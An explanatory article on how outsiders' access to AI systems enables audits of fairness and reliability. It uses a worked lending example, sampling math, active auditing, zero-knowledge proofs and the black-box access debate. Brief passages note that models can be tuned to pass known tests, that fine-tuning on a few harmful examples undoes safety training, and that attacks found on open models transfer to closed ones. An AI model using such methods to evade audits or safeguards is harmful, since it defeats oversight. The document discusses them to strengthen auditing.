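# How transparency of AI systems enables assessment of their reliability and fairness

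## What it takes to assess an AI system from outside

AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a place in a health programme or release on parole, and companies sell general-purpose models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The organisation that builds or uses such a system can test it at any time, but regulators, auditors, researchers and the people subject to its decisions usually cannot. They depend on transparency, which means outsiders' access to information about a system's model, its data, its decisions, the outcomes of those decisions, or how its developers built it. An audit is a structured assessment of a system, carried out by someone who did not build it, to answer a stated question.

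Most audits assess whether a system works or whether it treats groups of people fairly. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as claimed, including on new populations and over time. Fairness has several competing measures, and an outsider needs different information to compute each one.

### Where the demand came from

Demand for this kind of information predates modern AI and began with consumer credit. Lenders adopted scoring formulas in the second half of the twentieth century partly because vetting each application by hand took too long, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*. Credit bureaus computerised their files in the 1960s and 1970s. Memory was scarce, so they kept what they could count, such as the number of credit cards a person held, and dropped impressions of how responsible a borrower seemed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974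 then banned discrimination in credit by sex and marital status, and Congress added further protected groups in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from using race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in a score. However, lenders may use age if the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the Federal Reserve (2010) explained, so the law already required statistical evidence about how a formula performs. The Federal Reserve's *Staff paper on issues involved in the Boards request for public comment* (1979) discusses how the rest of the ban should apply to scoring, which was still unsettled at the end of the 1970s.

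A formula that leaves out race can still harm a racial group, which US law calls disparate impact. Regulation B included a test for disparate impact from 1977 until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted it in a final rule of April 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Applying the test requires comparing groups, and for most of that time the records did not allow it. The Federal Reserve noted that credit bureaus' files contain no demographic information except dates of birth. In 2003 Congress had to order a special study to learn how credit scores related to actual losses in different groups.

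In the 2010s journalists and academics began to make such comparisons themselves. The best-known case is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica obtained individual records through a public records request (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025, *Access Denied*) and reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*) conclude from this dispute that auditors can reach conflicting results from the same data when nobody has specified the measure beforehand.

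### One lender, two groups

An invented example shows how that happens. A lender uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications. Group A has 600 applicants; the lender approves 360, and 30 of them default. Group B has 400 applicants; the lender approves 180, and 20 of them default. Suppose also that 420 of the applicants in A and 240 in B would repay a loan if they got one, although nobody could know this in practice.

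| Measure | Group A | Group B | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 360 of 600 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | Decisions, with each applicant's group |
| Adverse impact ratio | reference group | 0.75 | The same |
| Default rate among the approved | 30 of 360 (8.3%) | 20 of 180 (11.1%) | Decisions, groups and repayment records |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 330 of 420 (78.6%) | 160 of 240 (66.7%) | All of these, plus outcomes for refused applicants, which do not exist |

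The approval gap, or demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 15 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the reference group's, here 0.75. An outsider can compute both from four counts, without knowing anything about the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires ratios of this kind in yearly audits of hiring software.

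The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted jointly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They cover employment, not credit, but an employer with the lender's ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold. A ratio below the threshold may not count as evidence of adverse impact if it is based on small numbers. With 600 and 400 applicants, chance would produce a gap of at least 15 points less than once in 100,000 times if the two groups' underlying rates were equal. With 60 and 40 applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in seven.

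The same guidelines tell employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept them, and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure. This gives employers an unusually strong incentive to keep the data an audit needs, but it may not last. In October 2026 a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old guidance was before the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

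Group B is approved less often than group A, but its approved borrowers default more often. This is weak evidence that the lender takes bigger risks with B and, if anything, favours it. There are only 50 defaults in all, and chance would produce a difference this large about three times in ten. An average over all borrowers also gives little information about those the lender only just approved, and a more lenient standard would show up among them.

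An auditor can also use repayment records to check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the events occur. Suppose the model gave every approved borrower a 9.3% risk of default. Fifty of the 540 loans defaulted, which is also 9.3%, so the model is calibrated overall. But it overstates the risk in group A by about one percentage point and understates it in group B by almost two. To find these errors, an auditor needs the model's scores, which a list of approvals and refusals does not include.

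The bottom row of the table covers the lender's errors. Of the people who would repay, the lender refuses 90 of 420 in A (21.4%) and 80 of 240 in B (33.3%), so creditworthy members of B are less likely to get a loan than those of A. Of the people who would default, the lender approves 30 of 180 in A (16.7%) and 20 of 160 in B (12.5%), so members of A are also more likely to be mistakenly approved.

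These measures conflict because the groups differ in how many members would repay, 70% in A and 60% in B. The conflict would remain even if the lender chose borrowers better. Suppose it approved another 60 applicants from B and all 60 repaid. Approval rates would then be 60% in both groups and default rates 8.3% in both, but the lender would be approving 91.7% of the creditworthy applicants in B and only 78.6% of those in A. A theorem shows that such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases, so somebody has to choose a measure, and that choice determines which records an auditor should ask for.

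### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

No lender has the numbers behind the bottom row, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The lender's records for group A show 330 loans repaid, 30 in default and 240 applicants refused. For group B, the counts are 160, 20 and 220. Even if the lender published everything it has, an outsider would still not know how many of the refused applicants were creditworthy.

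Even accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct, can't be measured without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The example stipulates this, so its accuracy can be calculated as 78% (80% in A, 75% in B). A real lender doesn't have this information, but it can report that 490 of its 540 loans, or 90.7%, were repaid. It could probably raise that figure by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid.

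Anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants might have repaid, so the approval rate among creditworthy people could be between 57.9% and 100% in group A and between 42.1% and 100% in group B. Even an auditor with every record cannot tell which group fares better on this measure without making some assumption about the refused applicants.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that using only approved applicants does not solve the problem. Among approved applicants the approval rate is 100% in every group, so the gap in the bottom row is always zero, whatever the lender does. Other measures that depend on repayment are less severely affected, but a gap of zero among approved applicants still does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. The approval gap avoids this problem because it does not depend on repayment, which is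 one reason to expect audits to rely on it.

Lenders train scoring models on the applicants they accepted, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes, and then use "reject inference" to assign likely outcomes to everyone else. The techniques include reweighting accepted cases and extrapolating from them, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). An auditor who relies on these inferred outcomes gets a result that depends on how they were inferred. If refused applicants in each group are assumed to repay at the same rate as approved ones, the bottom row becomes 60% and 45%, which are the approval rates. If a predictor instead gets group A right but finds only 44 creditworthy people among group B's 220 refusals, when there are really 80, the bottom row becomes 78.6% and 78.4%, which almost eliminates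 the disparity even though the lender's decisions are the same.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that, in general, this distortion grows with the product of the share of a group that the lender refuses and the predictor's average error among those refused. The same average error therefore distorts the estimate more for a group that the lender refuses more often. The error among refused applicants cannot be observed, so they estimate it from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those whose characteristics are common among the refused. This error estimate becomes unstable for kinds of applicant whom the lender almost never accepts.

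The proposed remedy is an algorithm that rewards exploration, which in lending means approving some applicants the model would otherwise reject and seeing whether they repay. In partly simulated settings, it achieved fairness and performance comparable to an algorithm with access to the true outcomes. In practice, the lender would lose money on some of these loans, and an outside auditor cannot make them. If the lender has already done so, the results are probably the most valuable repayment records an auditor could request.

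### Reliability as something to measure

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that reliability has no standard definition and that its use varies by industry. For AI, it defines reliability as consistency of performance over time and under varying conditions. A single test score before launch cannot establish that. Suppose the lender's model again predicts a 9.3% default rate the next year, but 14% of the new borrowers default. Nobody has altered the model, but the economy may have worsened, or the lender may have moved into a region whose borrowers differ from those in the training data. An outsider needs dated outcomes, broken down by population, to notice the change, and a log of which version of the model made which decision to explain it.

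Vadlamani and colleagues list such drift among the main difficulties of auditing deployed systems, along with outcomes that arrive late or never. Lending has both problems. A borrower can take years to default, so the evidence on this year's model may be complete only after the lender has replaced it.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, raise a further problem, because the same agent may do different things when it gets the same task twice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and split reliability into four parts:

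- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result
- robustness, whether performance survives a reworded instruction or a failed tool
- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, how bad the failures are

Consistency of outcomes is separate from accuracy. An evaluator can measure it by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from the task's success rate p, and averaging over the tasks. Two agents could both have 50% accuracy but very different consistency scores. If one completes the same half of the tasks on every run, p is 1 or 0 on each task and its score is 1. If the other has even odds on every task, p is close to 0.5 and its score is close to 0. A user could work around the first agent's failures but not the second's, and a report of average accuracy would not distinguish the two.

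A well-calibrated agent that is 80% confident should succeed 80% of the time. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group an agent's answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and average the differences, weighted by group size. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as a proxy for reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that agents need testing over their whole course of action, because a bad sequence of steps can still produce a result that looks fine. For that, an outsider needs activity logs or the means to run the agent many times.

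### What outsiders can see

An organisation can disclose the model, the data behind it, its decisions and their outcomes, or the development process. Cen and Alur examine several of these. Training data can reveal that a group is barely represented, but not how the finished system will behave, because the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Documents about the training process can expose a questionable choice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit of the formula might have forced someone to justify the weighting. The platform X published the structure of its recommendation system without the trained parameters. Readers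 could learn that about half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows, but not what the system would show to any particular person.

Tables that count an AI system's decisions and their outcomes are sometimes enough to assess it, even without individual records. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax administration's model for detecting fraud in childcare allowances. The institute could not query the model or see the data that went into it. It had only confusion matrices for each gender, which are tables that count a model's right and wrong predictions. Zaccour and colleagues report that the analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

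*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four types of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, and can retrain it. Grey-box access lies in between; the auditor might see the probabilities behind each output, for instance. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model and its development, such as documentation, training data, code, internal tests and deployment records. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to inspecting every component as well. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues think it falls well short of what a rigorous audit needs.

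With black-box access to the lender's model, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and see whether the answer changes. White-box access would let the auditor trace how the model uses the postcode to calculate the score. In either case, the auditor would still need the 1,000 applications to calculate the approval rates of 60% and 45%, and repayment records to see who defaulted. The applications and records are in the lender's files, so getting them requires outside-the-box access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly places access to outcomes a level above access to the model, and lists the analysis of drift among the things that access to outcomes permits.

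Auditors of general-purpose models must also ask which version they are being given. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes the version that customers use, with all its safeguards, from versions with minimal safeguards. Auditors need the customers' version to see how the product behaves in the world, and a less restricted version to measure what the model can do, because a model with all its safeguards may refuse tasks it is able to perform.

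What an outside assessor can see depends as much on who they are as on what information exists. Regulators can often compel disclosure, and Vadlamani and colleagues place their usual access somewhere between grey-box and white-box. An auditor hired by the company may see a good deal, but only within the scope agreed in their contract. Independent researchers and journalists can mostly only query the system, unless a records request or a court order gets them more. An affected person generally sees only their own case. In the US, an applicant in group B whom the lender turns down receives an adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that a lender must give. Even if those reasons are accurate, the applicant would have no way of discovering that the lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B.

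## What theory says can be learned from queries and records

If an auditor obtained the lender's 1,000 decisions, the approval gap of 15 percentage points would describe those decisions exactly. It would only estimate how the lender treats applicants in general, because another 1,000 applicants from the same population would give a somewhat different figure. The auditor can use statistical theory to calculate the likely size of the error, and therefore how many cases the audit needs.

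### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor draws n₁ applicants from group A and n₂ from group B at random, and finds approval rates of p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far the estimate typically lies from the true value, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For the lender, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the margin of error is 6.3 points either way, and the true gap probably lies between 9 and 21 points. With a tenth as many applicants, the margin would be 20 points.

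An auditor can also use the formula to work out how many cases an audit needs. The standard error is largest when both rates are near one half, where n applicants per group give a standard error of √(0.5/n). For a margin of 2 points, the auditor sets 1.96 × √(0.5/n) equal to 0.02 and gets n ≈ 4,800 per group. A margin of 5 points requires about 770. Halving the margin always quadruples the number of cases. Rates far from one half require fewer cases. If the lender approved about 90% of each group, around 1,700 cases per group would be enough for a margin of 2 points.

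The smaller group usually limits how precisely approval rates can be compared. If the lender has only 400 applicants from group B, the margin of error cannot fall below 4.9 points, however many records from group A it provides. An auditor with black-box access can submit extra applications from group B, but has to know what real ones look like for the resulting approval rate to apply to real applicants.

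### Rare failures

Claims about reliability often concern events so rare that an auditor may never see one. If a system fails with probability r on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on r is the value that makes this chance equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, the bound is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

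To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 in total. Short tests are easy to pass because a system that fails once in 10,000 trials would get through 1,000 trials without a failure 90% of the time.

The derivation uses a single value of r, so the bound applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested and the population the trials came from. Suppose a lending model makes a certain error on one in 1,000 applications from self-employed people and never on any others. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, the overall rate is one in 20,000, which is half the limit of one in 10,000. If the lender then moves into a market where 40% are self-employed, the rate becomes one in 2,500, four times the limit. The bound also doesn't cover an updated model, even if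 the population stays the same, because the new version has its own failure rate. An auditor who can run 1,000 trials a day needs a month to collect 30,000, so if the developer updates the model every month, each version is replaced just as the auditor finishes testing it.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Random sampling makes no use of what the auditor might know about how the model works, and that knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff, but doesn't know what the cutoff is. The application form records income in 1,000 steps. The auditor can query an income in the middle of the range, then one in the middle of whichever half must contain the cutoff, and so on, finding the cutoff in ten queries. The auditor can then count how many people in each group earn more than the cutoff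 and work out the approval gap without further queries.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) developed this idea into a general theory. The auditor knows the distribution of applicants and the family of models the company's model belongs to, but not which member it is, and wants to estimate the approval gap to within ε. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, as in the formula above. The paper also gives an algorithm for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. The algorithm varies one input at a time and searches for the point where the decision flips. If the inputs to a linear model are normally distributed in each group, the lowest achievable number of queries is about the smaller of d and 1/ε², where d is the number of inputs. For a model with 30 inputs and a margin of 2 points, these are 30 and 2,500, though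 logarithmic factors narrow the difference considerably.

The saving can disappear for flexible models. Yan and Zhang prove that if the family of models is rich enough, no method does substantially better than random sampling for some populations and models. Many neural networks are probably rich enough. So the method is most useful for simple scorecards, which are also the models a lender could most easily publish.

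An audited company may answer selectively. Even if it answers honestly, it could switch after the audit to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries but has a different approval gap. Yan and Zhang therefore study a stricter guarantee, under which the estimate must hold for every model in the family that fits those answers. This can require far more queries. In one of their examples, a handful of random queries is enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points, but the stricter guarantee requires the auditor to query roughly half of all possible applicants in one group.

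Later work has loosened some of the assumptions. Many active methods build a stand-in for the audited model and assume it behaves like the original, which is hard to achieve when the original is a large language model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses the stand-in only to choose which examples to query next. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) handles several groups at once. Yan and Zhang's code handles only two groups, so it could not run on a German credit dataset that sorts people into four combinations of marital status and sex.

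An auditor can also save effort by having the company do most of the evaluation and then checking its results. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, analyse this approach for cases where judging an output is expensive, for instance because an expert has to read it. In the simplest version, the auditor collects a random sample of cases, the company reports the result on each one, and the auditor re-evaluates a few at random. Suppose the sample has 2,400 cases and the reported rate differs from the sample's true rate by at least 2 percentage points. Then at least 2% of the reported results are false, and by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, about 150 random checks will expose at least one of them 95% of the time. In general, to detect an error of size g, the auditor has to evaluate a number of cases proportional to 1/g instead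 of 1/g².

Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor must still collect at least on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, however much it interacts with the company, unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If the auditor can generate suitable test cases artificially, from a random seed that neither side controls, this number also falls to about 1/g, but the result then applies to artificial cases. The protocols assume that the auditor gathers the cases after training has finished and that the company does not change the model during the audit.

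When the company and the auditor disagree about what counts as a failure, the protocol has to subtract twice their average disagreement from its tolerance. If their judgements differ by 2% on average, a tolerance of 5 points shrinks to 1 point, and at 2.5% the guarantee is gone. This is a serious limitation for judgements about safety or offensiveness, where careful people often disagree on more than 2.5% of cases.

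### Many overlapping groups

Everything so far assumes the groups are already chosen. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the rule approves half the applicants of each race and half of each sex. Separate audits by race and by sex would find no gap in approval rates, yet the rule refuses every Black woman and every white man.

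One remedy is to check combinations of attributes too, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so twenty attributes define about a million. Kearns and colleagues note, however, that the number of records needed to estimate 2ᵈ rates to within ε grows only in proportion to d/ε². An auditor who tests a million groups and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm needs roughly eight times as many records per group as an auditor who tests one.

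Small groups remain a problem, because a combination that covers one applicant in 1,000 will have only about ten members in a file of 10,000. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A group of 1% whose approval rate is 30 points below average then counts the same as a group of 30% whose rate is one point below. This makes the statistics manageable but gives only a weak guarantee to small minorities, who may be the people an audit most needs to protect. However, an auditor can't require equal treatment of every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

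Computation is the harder obstacle. An auditor can check a million groups one by one but not every combination of 60 attributes, so finding the worst-treated group requires a shortcut. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding this group is essentially equivalent to a known machine learning problem, predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone with accuracy slightly better than guessing. If a group has an unusual approval rate, membership in it helps predict who gets approved. Conversely, if the protected attributes help predict approval, the prediction rule picks out a group with an unusual rate. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem on all datasets, even when the groups are plain combinations of attributes.

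That is a worst-case result, and ordinary methods such as logistic regression often find such groups in real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit and train models on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. The hardness result matters mainly for how to interpret a clean audit. Anyone can confirm a badly treated group by counting once the search has found it, but a search that finds none may have missed one. This is plausible in practice. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study by the same researchers found that common techniques for making models fair often equalise rates for single attributes but leave substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

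This kind of audit needs only each person's protected attributes, the decision and, for some measures, the outcome. The company can keep the model and all its other inputs secret. But the company has to hold data on the protected attributes, which US lenders often lack.

### Why full disclosure does not settle which measure to use

Suppose now that an auditor has everything: the model, the records and the true outcome for every person. The measures of fairness can still conflict, as they did for the lender, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows exactly why. The setting is a tool that labels defendants as high or low risk, and four quantities describe its performance in a group:

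- the base rate p, the share of people who go on to reoffend
- precision, the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend
- the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk
- the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − miss rate) of them high-risk. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − precision)/precision false alarms for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives the identity:

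false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so precision, miss rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives.

Take two groups of 3,000 people with base rates of 50% and 40%, and a tool with precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in both. In the higher-rate group 1,500 people reoffend. The tool catches 975 of them and wrongly labels 650 of the other 1,500, a false positive rate of 43%. In the lower-rate group it catches 780 of 1,200 and wrongly labels 520 of 1,800, or 29%. A developer could adjust the tool to remove this difference, but another would appear in its place:

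| What the developer equalises | What then differs | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | False positive rate | 43% | 29% |
| Precision and false positive rate | Miss rate | 57% | 35% |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | Precision | 69% | 60% |

The dispute over COMPAS had this structure. In the data Chouldechova used, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The conflict matters more when the base rates are further apart. With base rates of 50% and 49%, the false positive rates in the example would be 43% and 42%, and few people would object.

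Chouldechova also shows how the difference in false positive rates can affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve more time on average than those in the other group. The gap equals the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example, the difference is 14 percentage points, so a label that adds 12 months produces an average gap of 1.7 months.

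An auditor who knows any three of the four quantities for a group can calculate the fourth, so a developer who publishes the base rate, precision and miss rate has in effect disclosed the false positive rate too. Disclosure can therefore show which errors each choice produces and whom they affect, but not which row of the table is fair. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The base rates also need scrutiny, because if the police detect a larger share of one group's offences, the recorded rates will differ even where behaviour does not.

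### Proofs that keep the model secret

A company may be willing to have its model checked against a chosen measure but not to show the model to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the company cannot later substitute different parameters that match it. The company then proves a statement about the committed model, such as "its approval gap on this dataset is below 5 points", and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model.

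*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) applies this to individual decisions. Each applicant receives a decision and a certificate containing a number, ε. The certificate guarantees that the decision would stay the same if the applicant's sensitive attributes, such as sex, took any other value and the remaining inputs changed by no more than ε. The company also proves that the decision came from the committed model, so it cannot use different models for different customers.

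The certificate covers only direct use of the sensitive attributes. A model that doesn't use race but relies heavily on postcode could receive good certificates and still approve one group far less often than others. A low ε is also ambiguous, because an applicant close to the cutoff will get a low ε even from a model that doesn't use sensitive attributes.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between groups instead. It derives an upper bound on the gap from the model's parameters and two kinds of population statistics: how much the groups' averages differ on each input, and how far individuals can be from their group's average. The company proves that it calculated the bound correctly, and the bound holds for any population with those statistics. This is faster than proving every decision the model makes on a test dataset, and the result of such a test might not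 carry over to other applicants. However, the bound limits only the difference between the groups' average scores, and the difference in approval rates can be much larger. If a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and all of group A scores 0.51 while all of group B scores 0.49, the average scores differ by 0.02 and the approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

Two systems from August 2026 show what such proofs now require. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves a reliability property called local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input, such as a typing error in a patient's symptoms, do not change the prediction. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for US bank supervisors and tests it on real mortgage applications from 2022.

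| Work | What the company proves | Scale | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Fairness of one decision | Two hidden layers of 2 to 8 units | 1.17 minutes on average (German credit data) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A bound on the gap between groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Zhong and colleagues | Robustness around one input | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
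| Uddin and colleagues | Approval gap in a dataset | 32,768 applications | 32 proofs, under 4 seconds each |
| Uddin and colleagues | Calibration error in a dataset | 32,768 applications | 32 proofs, about 15 seconds each |

Verification is much quicker, taking about 10 seconds in Zhong and colleagues' system. Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a conventional credit model, but it still is for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 9,600 outputs needed to estimate a gap to within 2 points would take 100 days.

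The larger weakness is the data. A proof can establish that a company did the arithmetic correctly on the records it committed to, but not that those records are genuine, complete or representative, or that they assign people to the right groups. Uddin and colleagues' software, for example, read a placeholder code in their mortgage data as a real number, which distorted the fairness statistic. They noticed the problem because it also made a proof fail, but a less conspicuous error could have produced a valid proof of a wrong figure.

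A bank could also choose which records to commit to. Uddin and colleagues address this by letting a random number determine which applications enter the test. In their demonstration, the number was fixed and published in advance, and they have not yet built the version that draws it from an independent public source. A proof about a model also doesn't guarantee that the company uses that model. To guarantee this, the company must also prove that each decision came from that model, as Yadav and colleagues require.

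Even with sound data, the verifier gets answers only to the questions someone thought to ask. The rule that approves only Black men and white women would pass separate proofs about race and sex. An auditor could notice and investigate the pattern using the underlying records, but not from the two valid proofs alone.

Secure hardware is another way to keep the model secret. The bank runs the test inside a protected part of a processor, which then issues a signed statement that the agreed program ran. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this is simpler and runs at almost normal speed, but the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. The examiner would also still have to find out where the bank's data came from.

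## Experiments that vary how much the auditor can see

In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues, who consider black-box access inadequate, call this claim unsubstantiated. Some professional auditors disagree with them. Researchers have begun to study the question by giving auditors different amounts of access to the same models.

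### The dispute over black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, answered each of the paper's five objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

| Objection by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
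| Auditors cannot study components, such as a filter, separately from the rest | An audit decides whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a job for whoever fixes it |
| A system can pass statistical tests despite biased reasoning, and developers can adjust it to pass tests they know about | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations inferred from outputs are often wrong | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
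| Auditors learn little about how to fix what they find | Finding problems and fixing them should be separate jobs, because combining them creates a conflict of interest |

O'Neil agrees that several of the objections are true but denies that they point to flaws. The main disagreement is about a system that passes its tests for bad reasons. Her answer depends heavily on the word "consistently". A developer can adjust a model to pass a fixed set of test cases, but would find it much harder to make it pass on every year's new applicants.

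Casper and colleagues also argue for white-box access. An auditor who has the model's parameters can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running such searches on open models and reusing the results. Retraining a language model on a few harmful examples can undo most of its safety training, which can reveal abilities it does not normally show.

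Inspecting a model's internal activity might also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which queries alone can rarely do. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Using queries, the auditor can only collect examples in which it does not, but white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups from that activity, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting internal activity are still imperfect.

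Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data or a company's own test results, helps auditors find problems and decide what to test. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor who learns that the people who labelled the training data were unrepresentative has a better idea of which biases to test for. A company's own test results show auditors what it has not yet tested. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could limit leaks by running their analyses remotely, without being able to copy the model's parameters, or by working on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

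The two sides disagree partly because they use "black box" differently. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the historical records that O'Neil relies on, which a company or regulator provides, count as outside-the-box access. The two sides also seem to have different systems in mind. O'Neil's approach suits a lender or a hospital that has already made thousands of decisions about people. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples concern general-purpose models, whose worst failures may not have happened yet and which have no historical records before release.

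### Varying access, queries and computing power together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested part of this dispute experimentally. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe, and gave it whatever an auditor with a given level of access would see. They trained the probe on examples with known answers and scored it on new ones.

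Goyal and colleagues varied three resources:

- access, starting with the model's final answer, then adding the raw score or word probabilities behind it, then the model's hidden layers one at a time
- data, the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor
- computing capacity, measured by the number of parameters in the probe

The experiment revealed a neural network's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between its input and output, in reverse order, starting with the one closest to the output. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random choices. Because they set the auditor's access and held the rest fixed, they can attribute differences in performance to access. This would be hard to do by comparing real audits, since auditors who get more access may also have more money, more time or a more cooperative company.

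### Estimating an approval gap

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each classifier took five inputs, including the person's group. They penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, so the gap in treatment varied widely. They then trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and used it to estimate the gaps of 253 others, with between 4 and 100 queries to each.

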